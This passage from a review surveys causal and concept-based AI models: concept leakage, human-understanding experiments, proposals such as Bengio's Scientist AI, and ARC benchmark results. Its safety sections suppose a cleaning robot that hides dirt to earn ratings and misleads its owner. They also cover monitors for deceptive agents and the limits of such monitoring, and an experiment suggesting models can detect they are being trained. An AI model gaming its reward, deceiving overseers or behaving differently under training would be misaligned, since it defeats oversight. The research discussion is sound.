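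Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, explain how this could harm a patient. A model might recommend cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. If the network encodes signs of spread in its score for grade, a clinician who corrects the grade will erase them.

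Ordinary accuracy figures can fail to show the problem at all. Parisini and colleagues compared two models of an artificial task, each about 99% accurate on both the concepts and the final answer. When they replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model was as accurate as a final step trained on the true concepts from the start, while the other was 30 percentage points less accurate.

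They also propose a way to measure leakage directly. For a concept c with predicted score ĉ and a final answer y,

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y)).

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The result is above zero if the score gives more information about the answer than the true concept does. In eight test settings, the average over all concepts had a correlation between 0.49 and 0.84 with the accuracy lost when true concepts replaced predicted ones.

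A low leakage score does not guarantee an understandable model. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage for one training run of each of four designs. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth scored 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so reading the concepts would not explain its answers.

### Repairs

The simplest fix is to round each score to yes or no, so that 3% and 0.1% both become "no". Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leakage if the two networks are also trained separately. Mahinpei and colleagues are more cautious, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts (twenty allow about a million combinations) can capture a surprising amount about a picture.

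*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) keeps the finer scores but penalises any variation in them that the concept doesn't explain. For a yes/no concept, training pulls the score towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. A 9 and a 0 are both "not a 4", so the penalty pushes their scores for that concept together.

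Other repairs limit how the concepts can combine. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) restricts which concepts may influence one another and the answer. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) spreads the concepts over a tree of smaller decisions. It proves that a tree with m decisions needs about m times as many random concepts as a single bottleneck to keep the classes distinguishable. The tree therefore makes it harder for a model to succeed with meaningless concepts.

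Removing all the extra information can make a model's answers worse, though. In the cancer example, a model that ignores signs of spread will recommend worse treatments. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage can be harmless if it meets two conditions. The extra channel must hold whatever information about the answer the concepts leave out, and each concept's contribution must stay in its own score. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that these conditions are not enough, because correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large harm even when the second condition holds exactly and the first almost exactly.

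They are most concerned about users who correct only a few concepts, as busy people will. Partial corrections can make a prediction worse even without leakage. Suppose a risk score is A + B, and the model overestimates A by 2 and underestimates B by 2. The total is right until a doctor corrects A, after which it is too low by 2.

Verghese and colleagues found that training a model to do well once every concept is correct does not reliably prevent partial corrections from increasing its error. They added a penalty for any correction along the way that increases the error, and report that combining the two kinds of training substantially reduced this harm without losing accuracy. But the bird model has 2¹¹² (about 5 × 10³³) possible sets of concepts to correct, which is too many to check.

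### Would different learners settle on the same concepts?

People would need to supply fewer concepts if machines tended to develop familiar ones on their own, as the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed they will. His natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the observation that most details of a system make no difference to anything far away. To predict how hard a gas will push on a piston, for instance, you need its temperature, volume and quantity but not the position of each molecule. Such summaries are useful for many purposes, so the hypothesis predicts that very different learners will settle on similar ones.

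Some evidence suggests that people would understand the resulting models. People can learn a new word from a few examples, which would be very unlikely if they considered every possible grouping of objects equally plausible. Information lattice learning, applied to Bach's chorales, recovered many of the ideas in a music theory course, although its designers had chosen the operations it could use. Saulus and colleagues found a variable resembling divisibility by 2 in networks trained to recognise multiples of 6.

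The evidence against the hypothesis is strongest if it means there is only one natural set of concepts. Traditional Polynesian navigators tracked a voyage by imagining how a reference island moved against the stars, and some Western anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency harbour. Both groups understood sailing between islands, but in different terms. Machines can also capture the right information without using human variables, as contrastive learning did in *CausalVerse*.

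*Constructing causal stories* (Shin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows in an experiment with 359 people that concepts also depend on goals. Participants watched cubes slide down ramps and predicted whether each would cross a finish line. The colours of the cube and the ramp indicated their friction, and the two frictions together determined which of four positions the cube reached. When the line was in the middle, knowing one of the two colours was enough to predict whether the cube would cross.

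The researchers then unexpectedly asked where exactly each cube would stop. People rarely chose a position on the wrong side of the line, but they often confused the two positions on the same side. For other participants, the line was between the third and fourth positions. These people were more likely to mistake position 2 for position 3 than for position 1, which reversed the earlier pattern.

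The physical scenes were essentially the same, but people grouped the outcomes differently because they had different goals. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that friction is the natural concept here, while the finish line matters only for this game. That seems fair, but people who use AI systems also have particular goals. A machine may learn about friction correctly and still group outcomes in a way that doesn't help someone who needs to know which side of a line each outcome falls on.

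### How large is too large?

A reader can trace a ten-line program by hand, but a model with 5,000 rules would take about 14 hours to read once at ten seconds a rule, and it contains about 12.5 million pairs of rules that might interact. In a world model that combines many small programs, a reader can't tell from the rule for pressing "left" what happens beside a wall. A reader can skip the rules that don't apply to a situation, but must first identify them.

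Size also depends on the vocabulary. The circuit for the greatest common divisor is far shorter with remainders than with subtraction alone, but only a reader who knows what a remainder is will find it easier to follow. The requirements for size and meaning therefore affect each other.

Models of different systems vary widely in size too. The heart-failure example needs seven numbers, while the larger light-tunnel task in *CausalArena* has a true graph with 57 links. With a simple weighted sum as its final step, a bottleneck for the bird photographs would have 22,400 weights, one for each pairing of the 112 attributes with the 200 species. Few people would read them all, even though each would have a clear label.

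People can fail to retain all the details of even much smaller systems. In another experiment, Shin and colleagues showed 482 people objects that did or did not switch on a machine. For most participants, either shape or colour determined the result, and the other feature was irrelevant. After 16 trials, the researchers unexpectedly asked these participants which object they had just seen. Only 45% were right, and 30% chose an object that matched on the relevant feature but not the irrelevant one. Among people who had seen only two trials, most of whom had not learned the rule, 15% made that mistake.

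The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have confused the last object with an earlier one. Still, the result suggests that a person who studies a causal model for one purpose will remember a smaller version suited to that purpose. For example, a doctor who uses a model only to decide who needs treatment may forget the part needed to choose between two drugs.

### Can people predict a model and catch its mistakes?

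Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing inside a model helps people use it. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple weighted sum. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people either saw its weights or saw only its output. Everyone received the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for all but one apartment. Differences between the groups therefore came mainly from how the researchers presented the model.

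In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model made the most accurate guesses about its predictions. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its weights. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better, on average, to copy the model's prediction than to adjust it.

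The researchers also included apartments that the model badly overpriced. Its weights added $350,000 for every bathroom, so a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms received $700,000 for the two extra ones. They expected that showing the weights might make people either more or less likely to correct such a mistake:

| Experiment | People | Main change | Effect of showing the weights on corrections |
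|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Smaller corrections without the warning, no clear difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the first two experiments, people who could work out the model's inflated price may also have kept their own estimates too close to it. The results of the third and fourth experiments fit this explanation and suggest two easy remedies: asking people for their own judgement first and pointing out unusual cases.

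Even eight weights seem to have been too many for the participants. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight did worst at guessing the model's output, following its advice and estimating prices. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

However, the researchers themselves had found the model's flaw by reading its weights, and used this knowledge to choose the misleading apartments. A readable model can therefore help an expert who inspects it before anyone uses it, even if it doesn't help a layperson handling one case after another. Doctors or engineers might do better than these participants, and the experiments covered only one kind of model in one setting.

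The model was transparent but not causal. Its $350,000 weight describes how prices differ between apartments with different numbers of bathrooms, and isn't a reliable estimate of what an owner would gain by adding a bathroom. Showing people a causal model might help them more, but we can't tell from these experiments.

### People supply their own causes

Shin and colleagues' last experiment suggests that people readily think in causal terms, which is encouraging for causal models. It also shows why a correct prediction is weak evidence of understanding. The 239 participants saw only where a cube started and where it stopped. The ramp sloped down towards the finish line for half of them. For the rest, it sloped the other way, so the cube somehow ended up beyond the ramp's high end. Both groups learned to predict, with roughly 80% accuracy, whether a cube would cross the line.

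The researchers then turned the ramp around and asked where cubes would go. They compared each person's answers with three possible explanations:

| Explanation that fitted a person's answers | Ramp sloped towards the line | Ramp sloped away from the line |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes slide downhill | 95 | 7 |
| Something pushes cubes towards the line | 6 | 27 |
| The ramp pushes cubes uphill | 0 | 45 |
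| None of these consistently | 19 | 40 |

In the experiment, most people agreed when an ordinary explanation fitted what they had seen. When it didn't, people with the same evidence reached different conclusions, which couldn't have been predicted from their success on familiar cases. The experiment tested people's own theories, not their understanding of an AI system's model, but readers of such a model could have similar hidden disagreements. To check whether they understand the model, researchers should ask them to predict the effect of an intervention they haven't seen.

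An explicit causal model can be used to answer such questions, which gives it an advantage over the apartment formula. But a person has to be able to work out the answer. If the variables in the heart-failure model were called X₁, X₂ and X₃, a cardiologist couldn't tell which one a patient should change. With 5,000 named variables, the cardiologist would need a computer to find the answer and would have to trust the result. Explicit causal structure therefore meets none of the three requirements by itself. It can help a reader predict the effects of actions once someone has given the variables recognisable meanings and kept the model small.

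## Which proposals for safer AI rest on explicit causal models?

Some researchers hope that explicit models could make powerful AI systems safer as well as more accurate. One idea is to give a system a causal model of what people want, so that it doesn't pursue the wrong thing. Another is to build a system that weighs different causal explanations of the world and has no goals of its own. A third is to replace all or part of the opaque network with a model or program that people can read.

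### A causal model of what people want

In value learning, an AI system infers what people want from their choices, behaviour or ratings, and then tries to provide it. The system may instead pursue something that merely accompanies what people want. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a good rating whenever its owner sees no dirt. During training the robot only vacuums, so visible dirt and actual dirt disappear together, and the ratings fit "remove the dirt" and "hide the dirt" equally well. If the robot has learned the second goal and later discovers that it can push dirt under the rug, it may do that instead of vacuuming.

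This is a spurious correlation, but while a cow ends up on a beach by chance, a robot that aims for high ratings has a reason to break the link between visible and actual dirt.

A 2021 proposal is to learn the owner's preferences as part of a structural causal model. The model would have separate variables for the actual dirt, the visible dirt, the owner's beliefs and the rating. The robot could then work out that hiding dirt raises the rating without giving the owner what they care about. The owner could inspect the model and correct one concept at a time. A developer could also follow the model's arrows to look for bad incentives. If a path runs from the robot's actions through the owner's beliefs to the robot's reward, the robot can gain by misleading the owner.

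Simple games would be a natural first test. Researchers would train a causal model and an ordinary reward model on human feedback from one version of a game, then change the game and check whether the causal model performs better. The rest of the system could remain an ordinary neural network. The closest existing results come from causal reward models for chatbots and robots. Some of these were less affected by biases that researchers had planted, but none produced a causal graph of what a person values.

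Critics object that "causal representation learning" has become a label for largely unrelated problems, such as finding variables in raw data and carrying results over to a new population. Progress on one may not help with another.

They also say that some of the problems are not causal in any interesting way. By their test, a question is causal if the data come from one set of conditions and the answer concerns another. Ordinary prediction is not causal by this test. Neither is standard reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, because the system chooses its own actions and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. Learning preferences may be causal, because nobody can observe a preference directly, and a preference can affect both what people do and what they say.

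Hidden preferences are a serious obstacle in the robot example. The owner rates only what is visible, so if the robot hides some dirt under the rug as an experiment, the rating stays high and the experiment supports the wrong model. The robot needs another kind of data, such as the owner's reaction after lifting the rug.

Critics also doubt that any method can predict how people would judge an action no AI has taken before, since there are no data about it. A causal model can help only if the mechanisms behind people's judgements stay the same. Even a correct model of people's preferences does not make a system act on them, so developers would still need a way to set its goals.

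### Keeping more than one explanation

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, proposes a "Scientist AI" modelled on an ideal theorist who explains observations but never acts on the world. In *AI Scientists*, he suggests using it to generate theories and check whether the actions of other AI systems could do harm.

The proposal should reduce the risk of confident mistakes about harm. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, argues that ordinary training tends to settle on one explanation of the data, even when many causal models fit equally well. The Scientist AI would instead give each explanation H a probability and average their predictions:

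P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, H) · P(H | data).

Suppose hospital records show that patients with a lot of a certain protein have more heart attacks, and a company wants to sell a drug that removes the protein. There are two explanations:

- A: the protein damages arteries. The drug would seriously harm 0.1% of patients.
- B: the body makes the protein to repair arteries that are already damaged. The drug would seriously harm 20% of patients.

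If both explanations fit the records equally well and were equally plausible beforehand, each has a probability of 50%. The average risk is 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 20%, or about 10%. If the safety limit is 1%, the system rejects the drug. A learner that keeps only one explanation might keep A, report a risk of 0.1% and approve the drug.

The caution disappears when the evidence improves. If a trial result is 1,000 times as probable under A as under B, the average falls to about 0.12% and the drug passes.

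Bengio also describes searching for a single plausible explanation H that predicts harm, and rejecting the action if P(H and harm) exceeds the limit. Explanation B would trigger this rule too, at 0.5 × 20% = 10%. But the search can miss a risk that is spread over many explanations. If a hundred versions of B each contributed 0.1%, none would reach the limit, although the probability of harm averaged over all explanations would still be about 10%.

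Both rules depend on the prior. Bengio suggests making an explanation's prior probability proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the length of its description in bits. If B's description is ten bits longer than A's, B starts out 1,024 times less probable. The records can't change this ratio, because they fit both explanations equally well. The estimated risk is then about 0.12%, and the system approves the drug without a trial.

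The system may also fail to consider B at all. Bengio regards missing explanations as the most serious error because they can make the system confidently wrong, whereas extra wrong explanations only make it too cautious. Missing explanations are also hard to detect, since a network that gives an explanation almost no probability will almost never generate it for checking. He suggests exploring unlikely explanations and including every theory in the scientific literature. At best, the system would then miss only explanations that people have missed too.

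### A predictor without goals

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build the Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The most detailed design so far comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They worry that training a network to imitate people may also teach it human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding it for answers people like may teach it to steer them. Their design has three stages:

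1. Software labels the training data. A measurement, a proof or the output of a computation counts as a fact. Almost everything else becomes a record that somebody said something. For instance, the data would include the fact that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upward, but the claim itself would remain an open question.
2. A neural network, the Predictor, learns to estimate the probability that any statement is true, given the data and whatever else the question specifies.
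3. Ordinary code decides what to do with each answer. It asks the Predictor how much releasing the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

In the mathematical formulation, the Predictor's answers are averages over structural causal models, with shorter models given higher prior probability. The variables are sentences such as "it rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". This avoids much of the difficulty of finding causal variables in pixels, because human language already has named variables.

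However, most of the data record what people said, so the network might interpret "X is true" as "well-informed people say X". Training therefore has to use the truth of each claim as a possible explanation for why someone made it. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn the intended meaning because one fact, such as a chemical's properties, can explain many people's statements at once, but they treat this as an assumption to test in experiments.

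The network does not list the causal models, so nobody can read them. Bengio cites TabPFN, the network that fills in missing entries in tables, as an early step in this direction. Instead of the models, readers would see statements that a second component, the Explainer, proposes as steps towards an answer. Suppose the question is whether a bridge will fail, and the Explainer suggests considering corrosion. If the Predictor gives corrosion a 30% chance, and failure a 10% chance with corrosion and 0.1% without it, the probability of failure should be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 0.1%, or about 3.1%. Training penalises the Predictor if its direct answer differs from this. Current language models get no such training, and *Latent Coherence* (2026) notes that their probabilities can break even simple rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1.

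To avoid giving the Predictor goals, developers would train it on a fixed dataset and never reward it for the effects of its answers. Suppose a bank is likely to collapse if enough people expect it to. A system rewarded when its forecasts came true could learn to cause a collapse by announcing one. The Predictor can still estimate the effects of publishing a forecast, but the actual outcome does not influence that round of training. Developers may add the outcome to the data for a later round as an ordinary observation. A company that kept whichever version of the Predictor pleased its users would break the rule, because developers may not choose between versions by their effects after release.

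In the bank example, more than one forecast may be self-consistent. A published forecast of 5% might lead to a 5% risk of collapse, and a forecast of 90% to a 90% risk. The code in the third stage would use a written rule to choose between them, such as preferring the forecast that does less harm.

### How strong is the safety argument?

Bengio and colleagues prove that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R.

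A Predictor is dangerous if using it would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit, even with the code that withholds risky answers in place. Suppose all the untrained Predictors that a random start could produce are grouped by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R is one in a trillion and C is a billion, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most 0.1%.

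The proof is short, but the result is useful only if C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because training never rewards harm, and that R should be small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. To harm 100 people over 100 critical messages each, it would have to misjudge 10,000 messages in the same direction. If each mistake had a 1% chance and the mistakes were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

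They use this figure only as an illustration, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. If the Predictor had one false belief, such as that flattery is harmless, it might misjudge all 10,000 messages at once. The relevant probability would then be the probability that the Predictor has this belief, which could be 1%. Bengio and colleagues note that widespread errors tend to put a Predictor in a group with a worse training score. This creates training pressure against the belief, but it does not make R small, because R is the largest share in any group.

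They acknowledge that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar scores, but failing to find any would not show that R is small. The argument also has several limits that they state themselves:

- It measures safety against the best estimate from the available data, which may miss a real hazard.
- It requires that many answers, each acceptable alone, do not add up to serious harm.
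- It assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice.
- It does not cover deliberate misuse, or the safety of an acting system built around the Predictor.

They also allow that the network may hold beliefs it cannot put into words. They argue that such beliefs could cause serious harm only through coordinated errors, so this objection too depends on the size of C and R.

The plan to use the Predictor to monitor other AI systems faces a mathematical limit. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any program that labels every agent safe or unsafe mislabels at least one. The proof constructs an agent that runs the program on itself and then does the opposite of what the program predicts. This rules out a monitor that is never wrong, but it is less damaging to one that blocks whatever it can't clear, because its mistake about that agent would be a false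 alarm. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls.

Another obstacle is the amount of training a monitor would need. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says that the monitor must be at least as smart as the agent it watches. The Predictor in the 2026 design does not start from an existing language model, so a monitor for the most capable agents would need its own training at a scale similar to theirs.

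So far the Scientist AI exists mainly as theory. Bengio and colleagues describe what the labelling software must do but give no finished algorithm. The papers on LawZero's research page include no results from a trained Scientist AI. They do include an experiment in which researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing language models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, at a chosen sentence. The models could often identify that sentence with perfect accuracy. Since some training methods cause similar disturbances, the researchers suggest that a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI.

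### A world model that people could read

A 2025 research agenda proposes a world model that people can read. A learner would compress a large body of observations into symbols and rules. The resulting model would be separate from any system that chooses actions, so people could study it before deciding how to use it. This should reduce the risk that an AI system relies on knowledge or pursues goals that its developers can't see.

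The agenda relies on compression to make the model readable. Suppose a learner has 1,000 recordings of falling objects, each taking 1,000 bits to store point by point, or a million bits in total. A program for gravity might take 2,000 bits, and each recording would then need only 100 bits for its starting point and measurement errors. The total falls to 102,000 bits because the learner stores the shared mechanism only once. Programmers do something similar when they put repeated code into a single function. The agenda's claim is that people could read a sufficiently compressed world model the way they read a large codebase.

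Bengio makes a similar argument for the Scientist AI. A few discrete statements are shorter than a large set of numbers, so a preference for short descriptions should favour explanations that people can follow. Explanations that reuse human concepts are shorter still, since they can refer to an existing theory instead of spelling it out.

However, the shortest program is often not the clearest. If the same equation happens to describe a cooling cup and a draining battery, a compressor can save space by using one unnamed function for both. A programmer would name the function and add comments, which make the program longer but easier to understand. A model of the whole world would probably also be far too long for one person to read. Teams manage large codebases with the help of meaningful names, documentation and colleagues who remember why they wrote the code, but a learned program would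 come with none of these.

Critics also object that even expert human knowledge is mostly not symbolic. A farmer can recognise a sick cow without being able to state a rule that a stranger could use to do the same. Such a rule may still exist, since people speak grammatically without being able to state the grammar. But the shortest accurate description of what a sick cow looks like may be a very long list of numbers.

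Bengio partly accepts this point. He expects people will be able to understand the concepts in an AI's theories even where the relations between them have no compact description. In chemistry, for example, exact quantum calculations are feasible only for a few atoms, so chemists use approximations, some purely numerical, to relate quantities they can name. A world model of this kind would be only partly readable, and how much it would help with safety depends on which parts influence dangerous decisions.

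The agenda is still a plan. The closest working systems are much narrower, such as the programs that *PoE-World* learned for Atari games and the rules that information lattice learning found in Bach's chorales.

### Readable code and small parts

Another approach is to write the AI system as plain code, or to assemble it from parts small enough for people to inspect. This approach is meant to reduce the risk from unwanted correlations and hidden goals that developers can't find in a trained network. In plain code, a programmer could see and delete a rule that green backgrounds mean cows. In the apartment-price experiment, the researchers found the excessive weight on bathrooms this way.

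Deleting a line does not always solve the problem, even when the weights are readable, because they can depend on each other. In the illness example, the full predictor relies mostly on the symptom. If a developer removes the symptom and leaves the small weight on the cause unchanged, the error variance rises from 0.9 to about 18, which is nearly as bad as guessing the average for everyone. Refitting the weight on the cause reduces the error variance to 10.

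If each part of the program describes a separate mechanism, someone can edit one part without changing the rest. In the heart-failure model, for example, they can change how age affects exercise and leave the four risks of heart failure as they are. Readable code makes unwanted correlations easier to find, but they are easy to correct only if the code also has this causal structure.

Weighted sums, short programs and concept bottlenecks are all readable to some degree, and they already work for small problems. The main doubt is whether readable systems could match trained networks at tasks such as recognising objects or writing fluent text. Nobody has written rules for these tasks that perform nearly as well as a network that learned from examples. Language models can now write much of the code, which makes a large program easier to produce. But someone still has to check it, and a bad rule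 may be about as hard to find in a million lines of machine-written code as in a network.

In the Scientist AI, a neural network makes the predictions, and plain code that people can audit decides which answers to release and which actions to take. People have less code to write and check than if the whole system were plain code, but the code's decisions still depend on the network's estimates of harm.

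### What each proposal needs

| Proposal | What causal learning must supply | How much depends on small data |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model of preferences | The variables and links behind people's judgements | A lot, because human feedback is scarce |
| Scientist AI | Probabilities for many causal explanations, including one close to the truth | Little, because it trains on a very large dataset |
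| Standalone symbolic world model | Variables, mechanisms and a compact way to write them, all learned from observations | Little, if recordings are plentiful |
| Readable code and small parts | Little, if people write the structure themselves | Some, because people's knowledge replaces part of the data |

The symbolic world model is the most demanding proposal, because it requires solving the problem that methods failed to solve in the light tunnel, and for the whole world instead of five inputs. The Scientist AI can keep several causal models, so it does not need data that single out the true one. A shortage of data should make it more cautious and less useful, but not more dangerous, as long as its explanations include the right one with enough prior weight.

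The same approach could help with learning preferences. Bengio would have a system consider every plausible interpretation of "harm" and avoid actions that are dangerous under any of them, rather than ask people to label examples of harm, which the system could learn too narrowly. A cleaning robot could keep both "remove the dirt" and "hide the dirt" as possible readings of its owner's ratings. Vacuuming satisfies both, while pushing dirt under the rug satisfies only one, so the robot could choose correctly without knowing which reading is right. It would still need help when no action is acceptable under both.

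## Have large models made explicit causal structure unnecessary?

Building causal structure into AI systems would be unnecessary if large networks already worked out causes and abstractions on their own. Some of the best evidence that they do comes from puzzles and games researchers designed so that memorised patterns would not help.

### Unfamiliar puzzles and games

In an ARC puzzle, a solver typically sees two to six pairs of small coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be that objects fall to the bottom, or that only the largest shape stays. It changes from puzzle to puzzle, so a solver can't practise it in advance. The puzzles assume some prior knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count, but the foundation that runs the tests publishes training puzzles that expose solvers to all the knowledge they need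 (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

The foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in early 2025, when leading models scored in the low single digits. The winning entry in that year's competition, which limited the computing power entries could use, scored 24%, according to ARC Prize. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%, and by November GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Leaks of the test puzzles could account for some of the rise, because the foundation has to send them to companies' servers to score their models.

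ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal and plan a way to reach it. People can solve all of the games. In the spring of 2026, the best AI systems could solve almost none of them: ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. Later models did far better, though not all of them:

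| Listed in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

The last column mixes results from two test set-ups. In the Standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter set-up, it also keeps its internal reasoning between moves, and software condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for the first set-up and 99.9% for the second. ARC Prize uses the Standard set-up to compare companies' models on equal terms, so the rise from below 0.5% in spring to 62.7% in September is the fairest measure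 of progress. The 62.7% score cannot safely be compared with the scores near 100% in the table.

Memory accounts for part of the improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the model could keep and condense its earlier reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use but rules out software built for the benchmark.

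GPT-6 Astra also learned the games quickly. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This counts as learning from small data only in the sense that the model had little experience of the task, because it had already trained on an enormous amount of text and code. That training seems to have supplied the prior that other researchers tried to build by hand.

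The notes Astra kept during the games look surprisingly like the explicit models those researchers wanted. Astra recorded where objects were, which control operated which mechanism and what sequence of moves to make, in a shorthand it made up for each game. When ARC Prize also let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game, including one that checked its predictions against what happened. According to ARC Prize, a much smaller language model that plays by writing and running Python won the first milestone prize in the 2026 competition. In these cases, large-scale training has produced systems that write explicit models when they need them.

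People could read some of this structure, but probably not all of it. Astra scored 37 points higher when it could keep reasoning that ARC Prize can't see, so the visible notes left out some of what the model used to play well.

The games also make it easy to learn about causes. A player can try any action at any time, so every move is an experiment. The rules are deterministic, so one trial can be enough to learn what an action does. In the heart-failure example, by contrast, nobody had intervened and the records might omit the patients' ages. ARC Prize describes the test as requiring "causal world models" and says that Astra passed, but adds that the games are less complex and open-ended than the real world. Doing well on the puzzles does not guarantee success in the games. Inkling 2 Small solved over 80% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scored below 3% on the games, where it had to find the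 rules by acting.

### Small networks that learn the puzzles

Two much smaller networks drew attention in 2025 because they had no training on text. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has 27 million adjustable weights and passes information between a fast and a slow component. ARC Prize measured its score at 32% on ARC-AGI-1, the original puzzles, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights and repeatedly revises a draft answer. Its developer, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, reported scores of about 45% and 8% on the same two tests, and her paper won ARC Prize's top paper award that year.

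Both networks trained on roughly a thousand puzzles, which their developers multiplied by recolouring, rotating and reflecting the grids. The training data included the worked examples from the test puzzles, but not the answers. This is legitimate, since any solver may study those examples, but it means training had adjusted the networks' weights to each test puzzle before they answered it.

In August 2025, ARC Prize analysed what made the Hierarchical Reasoning Model work. An ordinary network of similar size did nearly as well, so the two-speed design contributed little. Repeatedly revising the answer and using altered copies of the puzzles mattered much more. Training on other puzzles helped only modestly, and most of the performance came from training on the worked examples of the test puzzles. The network seems to have learned how to solve many separate puzzles more than a general way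 of finding rules.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a later network that did better on the original set. The network has 75 million weights and was trained from scratch on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles with two attempts per puzzle, and training and testing took just over four hours on one graphics processor. The designers built the grids' two-dimensional layout into the network and trained it on altered copies of the examples. It solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. These are the company's own figures, for puzzles whose answers are public.

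These results support the view that a suitable prior can replace a lot of data, at least for one narrow kind of problem. But the networks are still hard to read. Reading even the smallest one at one weight per second would take 81 days, and the reader would not find a rule such as "objects fall" written anywhere in it.

### What a capable agent must have learned

There is also a mathematical reason to expect capable systems to have causal knowledge. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that any agent making good decisions under a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of what affects its success. The better its decisions, the more accurate the model must be.

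The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices. As an illustration, take a simulated version of the hospital in which everyone who exercises by choice has an 8% rate of heart failure, but the rate is 12.5% if the simulator makes everyone exercise. An agent has to say whether a patient has heart failure, and scores a point if it is right. The experimenter then changes the simulation. With probability q, a patient has heart failure regardless, and otherwise the simulator makes the patient exercise. The overall rate is

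q + (1 − q) × 12.5%.

The agent should switch its answer from no to yes when this rate passes 50%, which happens at q = 0.43. An agent that confused seeing with doing would use 8% instead and switch at 0.46. The experimenter can find the point where the agent switches and work backwards to the rate it acts on. If the agent's accuracy is always within one percentage point of the best possible, this method gives the true rate to within about 0.9 points. Richens and Everitt use many such tests to recover the causal graph and its probabilities.

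The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent does well under every change in a very large set, which includes interventions on each relevant variable and random mixtures of them. Its behaviour can adapt to each change.
- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its score. A forecaster meets this condition, but a doctor who prescribes exercise does not.
- The best decision depends on how the environment works. If one answer were always best, the agent could succeed without learning anything.
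- The environment is not one of a few exceptional cases in which probabilities coincide exactly.

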